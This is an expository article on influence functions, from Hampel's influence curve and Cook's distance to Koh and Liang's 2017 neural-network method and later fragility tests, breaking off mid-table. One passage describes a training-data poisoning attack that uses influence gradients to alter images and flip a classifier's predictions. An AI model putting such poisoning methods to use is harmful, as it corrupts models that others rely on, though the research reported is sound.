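# Influence functions from robust statistics to large language models

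## Influence functions in statistics before machine learning

An influence function estimates how much a fitted model would change if one of the data points it was fitted to were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, first to learn how far a single bad measurement could distort an average, and then to find the data points that most affected a regression. Stanford researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017, and in 2023 a group from Anthropic and the University of Toronto computed influence functions for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

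Influence functions are now used to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. A language model that repeats a false claim may have learned it from particular passages in its training text, and a developer who wants to correct or understand the fault would like to know which ones. Methods that score training examples by their contribution to a given behaviour are called training data attribution methods. The most direct method is to delete a passage, train the model again and compare the results. That requires one full training run per passage, and the training text of a large model contains many millions of passages. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the model that has already been trained.

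### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest model has a single parameter, θ, which stands in for a whole set of measurements, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. To choose θ we need a loss, a number that grows as the model fits an example worse. A common choice is half the squared difference, ½(x − θ)², where x is a measurement. The training loss is the average loss over all the examples, and training is the search for the parameter values that minimize it. With squared differences, the best θ is the mean, which here is 4.

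The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, with one entry per parameter. For a single measurement x the gradient is θ − x, so at θ = 4 the five measurements have gradients 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6. These add up to zero because θ = 4 minimizes the training loss, with the −6 from the measurement 10 balancing all the others.

The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe its curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the parameters change. With one parameter it is a single number (1 in this example, whatever the value of θ), and with d parameters it is a d × d matrix. Curvature determines how far a given disturbance shifts the minimum. The shift is much smaller in a steep, narrow valley than in a shallow one.

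Leave-one-out retraining means training again without one example and measuring how the result changes. This is easy for a dataset of five numbers. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and removing 10 changes it to 2.5, a difference of −1.5. The influence function approximates this difference and is usually judged against it.

### Hampel's influence curve

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve, which is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, in 1968. Its best-known treatment is his article *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). He worked in robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain usable when the data depart from the textbook assumptions. Such departures were common. In *Robust Estimation* (1973), a survey of the young field, Hampel wrote that 5 to 10 per cent of the values in a data set were usually plainly wrong, through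 errors such as misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes or measurements from the wrong population. A spot check on medical data in one clinic had found 8 to 12 per cent.

John Tukey had worked out that even mild contamination makes the mean less efficient. If one measurement in ten comes from a normal distribution with three times the spread of the rest, the mean's efficiency drops to about 70 per cent, so it needs roughly ten measurements where the best estimator needs seven, and the median becomes more efficient than the mean. Hampel also worried that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at, so nobody was informally setting aside odd values before taking an average.

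To measure an estimator's exposure to such errors, he treated it as a rule T that turns a probability distribution F into a number. Mix into F a small fraction ε of extra probability, all of it at one point x, and write δₓ for the distribution concentrated at that point. The influence curve is the resulting change in the estimate per unit of contamination, as the contamination shrinks to nothing:

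IC(x) = limit as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Each observation in a sample of n has a weight of about 1/n, so adding one at x changes the estimate by roughly IC(x)/n.

If F has mean μ, the contaminated distribution has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence curve of the mean is x − μ. This curve is unbounded, so a single observation far enough out can move the mean by any amount. For the median m of a smooth distribution, the curve takes only two values, 1/(2f(m)) to the right of m and −1/(2f(m)) to the left, where f(m) is the density at the median. An observation just above the median therefore has the same effect as one a million units above it. Hampel called the largest absolute value of the curve the gross-error-sensitivity. It is infinite for the mean and finite for the median, which he described as "least affected by single gross errors".

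Real measurements in Hampel's survey show how much a single value can shift the mean. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published data on how much two drugs prolonged sleep, and textbooks copied the figures for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten differences between the drugs lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58, but it falls to 1.24 without the 4.6. The median of all ten is 1.30, and eight other estimators, of very different construction, gave values between 1.25 and 1.40.

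Statisticians could also design an estimator by choosing the shape of its curve first. The slope of the curve gives the effect of rounding and other small shifts in an observation, and observations where the curve is zero have no effect on the estimate. The curve for Peter Huber's estimator is a straight line near the centre, like the mean's, but becomes flat beyond a chosen distance. Hampel preferred to bring the curve smoothly back to zero, so that clear outliers had no effect. These changes made the estimators slightly less efficient on perfectly clean data.

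Hampel recognized that the influence curve describes infinitesimal changes and has to be extrapolated to real samples. He paired it with a second measure for large disturbances, the breakdown point, which is the fraction of gross errors at which an estimate becomes worthless. The breakdown point is one half for the median and close to zero for the mean.

A remark in the survey anticipates the machine-learning formula. Hampel noted that the influence curve of a maximum likelihood estimator, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, is a multiple of the derivative of the log likelihood. The negative log likelihood is a loss, so its derivative is a gradient, and the multiple is an inverse curvature.

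### Leverage and Cook's distance

Unlike an average, a regression predicts an outcome from several explanatory variables, so an observation can be unusual in its outcome, its explanatory variables, or both. Suppose nine points have positions between 0 and 1 on an explanatory variable and a tenth is at 100. The fitted line will pass almost exactly through the tenth point, whatever its outcome, so its residual (the gap between observation and prediction) will be tiny. An analyst who looks only for large residuals will miss the point that most affects the line. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, argued for finding such points because a few cases can affect the least squares fit so strongly that it reflects their oddities more than the overall relationship.

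The measure of position is the leverage. Let X be the table of explanatory variables, with one row xᵢ per observation. The leverage of observation i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

An observation's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and equals the change in its prediction when its observed outcome increases by one unit. The leverages of all n observations add up to the number of coefficients, p, so their average is p/n.

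Analysts in the mid-1970s thus had two numbers for every point, a residual and a measure of position, and no agreed way of weighing one against the other. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them by asking how far the fitted coefficients travel when the analyst deletes the point. If b is the vector of coefficients from all the data, b₍₋ᵢ₎ the vector without observation i, and s² the estimated variance of the errors, the distance is

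Dᵢ = (b₍₋ᵢ₎ − b)ᵀ XᵀX (b₍₋ᵢ₎ − b) / (p s²)

Cook judged how far a deletion moves the estimate by using the confidence region around b, the set of coefficient values that the data do not rule out at a given level. He thought a deletion that moved the estimate to the edge of the 50 per cent region could be a cause for concern. In an uncomplicated analysis, he wanted the estimate to stay well inside the 10 per cent region after every deletion.

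Taken literally, the definition calls for n + 1 regressions, one with all the data and one for each deletion. Cook showed that a single regression is enough, because the change has an exact formula in terms of the full fit. With eᵢ for the residual,

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

and from this it follows that

Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/p) · hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

where tᵢ is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. The distance is a product of how badly the point fits and how much its position counts. Cook illustrated the trade with four imaginary points whose studentized residuals were 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 and whose leverages were 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All four have the same distance. In a regression with three coefficients and 27 observations, deleting any one of them would carry the estimate to the edge of the 95 per cent region, though only the last two would count as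 outliers.

Cook tested his distance on real data, a regression of United States employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The studentized residual was largest for 1956, and 1962 had the most unusual combination of values for the six variables. The distance was largest for 1951, which could not have been identified from either of those measures alone. Deleting that year moves the estimated coefficients to the edge of their 35 per cent confidence region. Cook added that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

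He also extended the measure from the coefficients to any particular prediction made with them. This is close to the modern question, which usually concerns one output of a model rather than its parameters. He proved that, in the units of his measure, deleting an observation affects no prediction more than the one at its own position. So if the effect there is negligible, it is negligible for every other prediction.

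Statisticians disagreed about whether these diagnostics needed Hampel's theory. Cook and Weisberg (1982) tried to base them on the influence curve in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, the monograph that later authors cite for the general formula. But Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, judged that in this setting the curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help". An analyst had to construct the curve, choose among several finite-sample versions and decide how to reduce the result to one number, and Cook thought these steps obscured the problem even in ordinary regression. He kept the idea of slightly changing an observation's weight but dropped the curve.

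### The general formula

That idea leads to a formula for any model fitted by minimising a smooth loss. The loss on an example z is L(z, θ), where θ now stands for all the model's parameters. The training loss J(θ) is the average of L over the n training examples, and θ* is the value of θ that minimises J.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the altered loss

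J(θ) + εL(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, so θ(0) = θ*. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which gives leave-one-out retraining. Between these two values, z counts for part of its normal weight. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this map from weights to parameters the response function.

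At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, for every ε we have

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation determines θ(ε) without giving an explicit expression for it. The implicit function theorem covers the situation: if the equation holds at ε = 0 and the matrix of its derivatives with respect to θ is invertible there, then near ε = 0 the solution is a smooth function of ε, and we may differentiate the equation term by term. The matrix in question is the Hessian of J at θ*, which we call H. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

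H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

A further term, in which ε multiplies the second derivatives of L, vanishes at ε = 0. Solving for the rate of change,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient gives the direction in which the example's loss rises most steeply. The minus sign reverses that direction because extra weight on an example moves the parameters to lower its loss. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large along directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) describes the same calculation as replacing the training loss near θ* with a quadratic approximation and taking a single step towards the new minimum.

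To estimate the effect of removing z, multiply the rate by the change of weight, −1/n:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Usually one cares about some output of the model, f(θ), such as its loss on a test example or the probability it gives to a particular sentence. The chain rule supplies the effect of extra weight on f:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The right-hand side is a single number that compares the direction in which f changes with the direction in which the example's loss changes, after the inverse Hessian has adjusted for the shape of the training loss. Later work calls the output f the query. After computing H⁻¹∇f for a query, one can score each training example with only that example's gradient and one dot product.

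### The formula on five numbers

Return to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with θ* = 4, a Hessian of 1 and n = 5. The gradient for the measurement 10 is −6. The formula predicts that its removal will change the mean by (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2, and we know that the true change is −1.5. The same calculation for each measurement gives this:

| Measurement removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Predicted change in the mean | Actual change |
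|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The predictions have the right signs and order, but each is four-fifths of the true value because the formula uses the curvature of the training loss on all five measurements. Removing the measurement 10 leaves only four-fifths of that curvature, so the same gradient moves the minimum further, by −1.2/0.8 = −1.5. The factor 0.8 is one minus the leverage, which is the denominator in Cook's exact formula. When only a mean is estimated, X is a column of ones and every observation has leverage 1/5.

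For an average the error is harmless, since it shrinks all the scores alike. In regression the leverages differ, so the error can change how the observations rank. In an example from Cook's 1986 paper, deleting either of two cases, A and B, has the same effect, but the two behave very differently at intermediate weights. The numbers Cook gives for their curves near full weight imply a leverage of 0.95 for A and 0.01 for B. The infinitesimal formula would therefore give 5 per cent of A's true deletion effect and 99 per cent of B's, making B look about twenty times as influential as A. Cook used the example to criticize deletion. He argued that it treats a case as either perfectly good or worthless, while an analyst may have milder doubts, for instance that one case has twice the error variance of the others. Under that kind of doubt, B does matter more than A. A small change of weight and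 a deletion are different experiments, and their results agree only when the leverage is small.

Estimating the effect on an output adds another approximation. Let the query be the loss on a new measurement of 5. At θ = 4 this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will raise it by (−1) × (−1.2) = 1.2. In fact θ falls to 2.5 and the loss rises to 3.125, an increase of 2.625. Leverage accounts for 0.3 of the 1.425 gap, and the other 1.125 comes from the curvature of the query's loss, which a first-order estimate leaves out. Both errors would be very small with five thousand data points instead of five, because each point would be a much smaller part of the whole.

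The median behaves differently from the mean, and this contrast interested Hampel. The median of these five numbers is 3, and removing either 10 or 4 changes it to 2.5. If a typing error turns the 10 into 1,000, the mean rises from 4 to 202 but the median stays at 3. The median's influence is bounded because it minimises the average absolute difference |x − θ|, and the gradient of that loss is +1 or −1 however distant the measurement is.

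However, the Hessian formula fails on this sample because it would divide by zero. The absolute difference consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Hampel's curve avoids this problem because it starts from a smooth distribution, over which the average absolute difference has curvature 2f(m) at the median. Dividing the gradient by this curvature gives exactly the two heights of the median's influence curve.

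### What the derivation requires

The loss must thus be smooth, meaning that it has second derivatives and that they carry information about how the minimum will move. The other requirements concern the point θ* at which we evaluate the formula.

The loss must have only one minimum, because the derivation follows a single solution as it moves away from θ*, and leave-one-out retraining is sure to reach that solution only if there is no other. Strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction at every point, guarantees a single minimum. Without it, retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

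The Hessian must also be positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upward in every direction at θ*. Suppose we fit the five numbers with two parameters, a and b, whose sum is the prediction. Any pair that adds up to 4 minimizes the loss. The loss has zero curvature along the line of these pairs, so the Hessian has no inverse. We therefore cannot determine how far a or b would move separately, although their sum is as well determined as before. Negative curvature is worse in practice, because the Hessian may still have an inverse, which can give a displacement with the wrong sign.

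Finally, training must have reached the minimum, because the derivation assumes a gradient of zero. Suppose training on the five numbers had stopped early, at θ = 3.5. The formula then predicts that removing the measurement 4 will change θ by −0.1. Retraining to the minimum without it gives a mean of 4, a change of +0.5. All of that change comes from the extra training, since removing the 4 does not affect the mean. Bae and colleagues conclude that in such cases the retrained model is the poorer guide to the example's influence, because longer training has a much larger effect than removing the example.

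Linear regression meets all these requirements, provided no explanatory variable is a linear combination of the others. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, also meets them when its loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates for this model closely match leave-one-out retraining. Neural networks commonly have more parameters than training examples, and therefore many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

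## The 2017 Stanford paper that brought influence functions to neural networks

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford University made the formula from early 1980s statistics usable on modern models. They gave an efficient way to compute it for models with a great many parameters and ran a series of experiments on its possible uses. One experiment used a small neural network that was neither convex nor fully trained, so it failed two of the formula's requirements.

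### The size of the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting the network's Hessian would take about two million times as many operations as inverting the classifier's. Computing the Hessian also requires adding up the second derivatives for every training example.

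However, the influence formula only requires the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, the gradient of the query. This inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) has only one number per parameter, and Koh and Liang's method computes it without writing down the Hessian.

It relies on a technique that Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, had worked out for neural networks. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move, so we can find its product with a vector v by moving the parameters a tiny distance r in the direction v and seeing what happens to the gradient:

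Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + rv) − ∇J(θ)] / r

This takes two gradient calculations, without building the matrix. But when r is small, the two gradients are nearly identical, and subtracting them loses most of the digits to rounding error. Pearlmutter avoided this by differentiating with respect to r, applying the usual rules of calculus to each line of the program that computes the gradient. This gives the exact product and takes about as much computation as one more gradient. He also pointed out that an older method, conjugate gradient, could be used to get from these products to the inverse.

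### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

Conjugate gradient treats the inverse as a minimization problem. The vector H⁻¹v is the value of t that makes

½ tᵀHt − vᵀt

as small as possible, because the gradient of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero only when t = H⁻¹v. With a curvature of 2 and a vector of 1, the expression is t² − t, and its minimum is at 0.5. The method walks down this bowl one direction at a time and picks each direction so that a step along it does not spoil the progress along the earlier ones. It reaches the exact answer after as many steps as there are parameters, and usually comes close much sooner. But each step needs the product Ht over the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large. (Exact solutions for deep networks are still a subject of research. Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, describes an algorithm whose time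 and storage grow linearly with the number of layers.)

Koh and Liang's faster alternative came from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. Their algorithm, LiSSA, trains convex models, and Koh and Liang borrowed the part of it that estimates an inverse. The estimate starts from a series that holds when every curvature of H is above 0 and no greater than 1:

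H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying the series by v and collecting the terms gives a recursion that starts from x₀ = v and repeats

xⱼ₊₁ = v + (I − H)xⱼ

If the curvature is again 2 and the vector is 1, the answer should be 0.5. But this curvature is too large for the series to converge, and the recursion alternates between 1 and 0 forever. So we first multiply the curvature by a step of 0.25, which makes it 0.5. The recursion then gives 1, 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, 1.875, and so on, approaching 2. This is the inverse of the scaled curvature, and multiplying it by the step gives 0.5.

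In this example the distance to the answer halves at each step. If the curvature were 0.02, the same step of 0.25 would reduce the distance by only half a per cent. A network has large and small curvatures in different directions. The largest curvature limits the step size, and the smallest determines how many repetitions the recursion needs.

LiSSA reduces the computation in each repetition of the recursion by replacing the full Hessian with the second derivatives for one training example drawn at random. A repetition then takes about as much computation as the gradient of a single example, and the result is still right on average. To reduce the noise, one runs the recursion several times and averages the results. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this amounts to a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, on the same quadratic function that conjugate gradient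 minimizes. They had restricted the method to generalized linear models such as logistic regression, where the second derivatives have a very simple form. With Pearlmutter's products, Koh and Liang could run it on any model whose gradients a computer can calculate, and they found it significantly faster than conjugate gradient.

The user has to choose the step, the number of repetitions and the number of runs. Koh and Liang advised tuning the step until the recursion converges. They found that the number of repetitions multiplied by the number of runs need only be about the number of training examples. Later software provides default settings. A PyTorch re-implementation divides the curvature by 25, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, while Darkon, a TensorFlow toolkit, divides it by 10,000. Neither default guarantees that the recursion will converge on a new network.

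Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) for the query's gradient further reduces computation, because the same IHVP can be reused for every training example. Starting from the training gradients would require one IHVP per example, or 55,000 for Koh and Liang's digits. However, each new query requires a new IHVP.

### Damping, unfinished training and corners in the loss

When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss curves downward), the quadratic function that conjugate gradient tries to minimize has no minimum, and the LiSSA recursion grows without limit. Koh and Liang addressed this with damping, which adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of −0.004 becomes 0.006, and its inverse changes from −250 to about 167.

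Damping also alters directions in which the curvature was already positive. A curvature of 0.001 has an inverse of 1,000, but damping reduces the inverse to 91, so the estimated parameter change in that direction is much smaller. The choice of λ therefore affects the answer as well as the stability of the calculation. Koh and Liang compared damping to adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

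They also had an argument for models whose training had stopped early. Suppose we remove an example and then take one step to the minimum of the quadratic approximation to the loss. To a first approximation, that step is the sum of the influence estimate and the progress that further training would have made anyway, which is the same whichever example we remove. In the earlier example of the five numbers, with training stopped at 3.5, the common part is the +0.5 that carries θ to the mean, and the influence estimate for removing the measurement 4 is −0.1. An offset shared by all the examples doesn't change their order. But the argument covers only one step on a quadratic approximation, and retraining a network takes many thousands of steps on the real loss.

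The remaining difficulty was losses with corners. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Like the absolute difference that defines the median, this loss has no curvature away from its corner, so the second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to that corner. Koh and Liang replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

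t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. Its curvature is concentrated near the corner, where it reaches 1/(4t), or 250 for t = 0.001.

Koh and Liang tested the smooth hinge loss on a linear SVM that told handwritten 1s from 7s. They removed each of 100 influential training images in turn, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. With the original hinge loss, the estimates greatly overstated the changes. With the smooth version, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

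### Comparison with leave-one-out retraining

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 of the images, with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters so that the model met the formula's requirements. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and estimated the influence of every training image on its loss. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimates, removed each one in turn and retrained. The estimated and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 repetitions, which is fewer draws in total than there are training images. A single run gave noisier results but still identified the most influential images.

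They also tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole of an image. It had seven sets of convolutional layers but only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the images because they had to retrain it many times. It had not reached a minimum after 500,000 iterations, as shown by the drop in training loss from 0.14 to 0.12 over another 500,000. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in the test loss was 0.86.

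### What the inverse Hessian contributes

Nearest-neighbour search is a simpler way to find relevant training data, since it just returns the training images most similar to the test image. Koh and Liang explained the difference with a logistic regression on 1s and 7s. If the label y is +1 or −1, p is the probability the model gives to the correct label of a training image x, and pₜ is the same for the test image xₜ with label yₜ, the influence of extra weight on the test loss is

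−yₜ y (1 − pₜ)(1 − p) xₜᵀH⁻¹x

The factor 1 − p is large for training images that the model gets wrong, so those images count for more. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, many images with almost no real influence received high scores. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s. They differed so much from the test image, by the model's measure of similarity, that they lowered the probability it gave to the test image being a 7.

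### Four uses

Koh and Liang first used influence functions to explain predictions. They compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a leading image network of the time, with every layer frozen except the last, and the other was an SVM with a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel. Both correctly classified a test image of a fish. For the SVM, a training image's influence fell off with its pixel distance from the test image, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The two most helpful images shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, and the fifth most helpful was a photograph of a dog.

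The second use was diagnosing a mismatch between training and test data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were under ten, and 3 of these had returned. To create a mismatch, they deleted 20 children who had not returned, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was not apparent from the coefficients, because 14 other features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. They then estimated the influence of each training example on the prediction for one misclassified child. The 4 remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next training example, and the 3 who had returned made the prediction worse.

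The third use was finding mislabelled training data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset, trained a logistic regression and simulated a person checking the emails, starting with those that had the most influence on their own loss. This influence estimates how much worse the model would fit an email if it had not been trained on it. Checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking at random. The advantage over training loss fits Cook's work on linear regression, where an example's influence on its own loss is proportional to its squared residual times its leverage, while its training loss depends only on the residual.

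Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack a model. They used the derivative of the influence with respect to a training image's pixels to find changes that would raise the loss on a chosen test image. They kept the changes too small to see and retrained the last layer of Inception after each round. The model had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and they attacked each of these separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of the predictions (57 per cent), altering two flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a set of 30 photographs of Koh's dog, a single altered training image could flip 16 predictions. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data. They also noted that the altered images had moved a long way in the network's final layer of features, where a defender might detect them.

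### The claim and the evidence for deep networks

In the abstract, Koh and Liang wrote cautiously that "approximations to influence functions can still provide valuable information" for models that don't meet the theory's assumptions. In the introduction, they made the stronger claim that the estimates "remain accurate even as the underlying assumptions of differentiability and convexity degrade". For deep networks, the evidence for the stronger claim is the correlation of 0.86 for the small convolutional network.

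That network was unusual in having about half as many parameters as training images. Most deep networks have more parameters than training examples, which gives them many minima. Retraining also started from the existing parameters, which made the model less likely to end up in a distant minimum. Because Koh and Liang selected the 100 images by their estimated influence, the test could show that large estimates were usually right, but it could not reveal influential images that the method had missed. They reported results for one misclassified test image, although they said the trend held more broadly.

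The other experiments add little evidence on this point. The models that classified patients and emails were logistic regressions, and training only the last layer of Inception is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression on fixed features. The smoothing test used a linear SVM. Many networks have similar corners in their layers, but the convolutional network used a smooth activation function instead, so no experiment combined smoothing with a deep network. In later tests on ordinary networks, influence estimates agreed much less closely with retraining.

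### Uptake to 2020

The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Koh and Liang released their code. By 2019, researchers had used influence functions to produce confidence intervals, investigate the sources of bias in models, study people's trust in predictions and strengthen data-poisoning attacks, according to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019).

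This follow-up from Stanford tested whether the estimates still work when a whole group of examples is removed, a question the 2017 paper had left open. On each of five datasets, the researchers built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data, and retrained the model without each one. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small. As with single deletions from the five numbers, the formula uses the curvature of the full data, and the error grows with the size of the group. Removing both 4 and 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2, but the formula predicts a fall of only 1.2. The researchers also constructed cases in which the correlation breaks down. All the models were binary or multiclass logistic regressions.

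They then applied the method to 392,702 sentence pairs that paid online workers had written for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A worker's influence on the model's performance did not correlate with the number of pairs he or she had written. From this they concluded that people who collect such data should focus on the quality of each worker's examples rather than the number. However, their classifier was weak, choosing correctly among three answers only 50.4 per cent of the time.

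Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They trained it to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to do natural language inference, and checked the influence estimates by deleting a tenth of the training examples and retraining. Deleting the examples with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 6.0 per cent on sentiment and 11.6 per cent on inference. Deleting a random tenth lowered it by 1.7 per cent on sentiment and left it almost unchanged on inference. Deleting the examples with the most negative influence should have raised confidence, but on sentiment the rise was 0.2 per cent, within the reported uncertainty of 0.5. These results are reasonable support for the top of the influence ranking,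 but weak evidence about individual examples, since each deletion removed a thousand of them.

Han and colleagues also used the method to look for flawed patterns that a model had learned from its training data. In one test, BERT correctly classified "The secretary encouraged the manager" as following from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most supported this answer included one with two identical sentences and others whose sentences shared several words, which suggests that the model was relying partly on overlapping vocabulary. A map of the important words in the test pair could not have traced this reliance to particular training examples.

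Even so, the calculation required so much computation that the researchers froze eight of BERT's twelve layers and cut each training set to 10,000 examples. Scoring those examples for one test sentence still took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

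## Tests against retraining that found the estimates fragile

Koh and Liang's evidence for deep networks came from a single network with 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on networks with up to 50 layers and 25 million parameters. They found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, and several groups have since tried to explain or overturn its results.

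### The test procedure

For each network, Basu and colleagues chose a test example and computed the influence of the training examples on its loss. They then removed selected training examples one at a time, each time continuing training from the parameters the network had already reached, and used the resulting change in the test example's loss as the ground truth. Retraining from random parameters would have taken far more computation. When they compared the two procedures, the final parameters were close and the correlations were similar.

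They used two correlations to compare estimated and actual changes. Pearson's measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how well the two sets of values agree on the ranking of the examples. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for unrelated values. Basu and colleagues preferred Spearman's because people who use influence functions usually want to rank training examples correctly by importance. The correlations below are Spearman's unless marked otherwise.

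### Small networks

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Networks for such a small dataset have few parameters, so the Hessian can be inverted exactly, which avoids errors in computing the IHVP. The researchers trained each network for 60,000 steps, then for 7,500 more after each removal.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, and with damping of 0.001 the correlation was 0.51. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it dropped considerably as depth increased to eight layers. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA's estimate made the results only slightly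 worse, though the difference was larger in deeper networks.

Basu and colleagues then returned to Koh and Liang's small convolutional network, trained on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, they confirmed the good result for the 100 training images with the largest estimates, but the correlation with retraining ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38 depending on the test image. Agreement was much weaker when they removed 100 images at the 30th percentile of the influence scores. The true effect of such an image is probably tiny, so small disturbances in retraining can hide it. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image.

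### Deeper networks and ImageNet

The next comparison covered well-known image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is a small convolutional network from 1998 with about 44,000 parameters. The VGG and ResNet networks date from the mid-2010s, and the numbers in their names count their layers. For each network, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and one with a mid-range loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time.

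| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, middle image | MNIST, highest-loss image, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, middle image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
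| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
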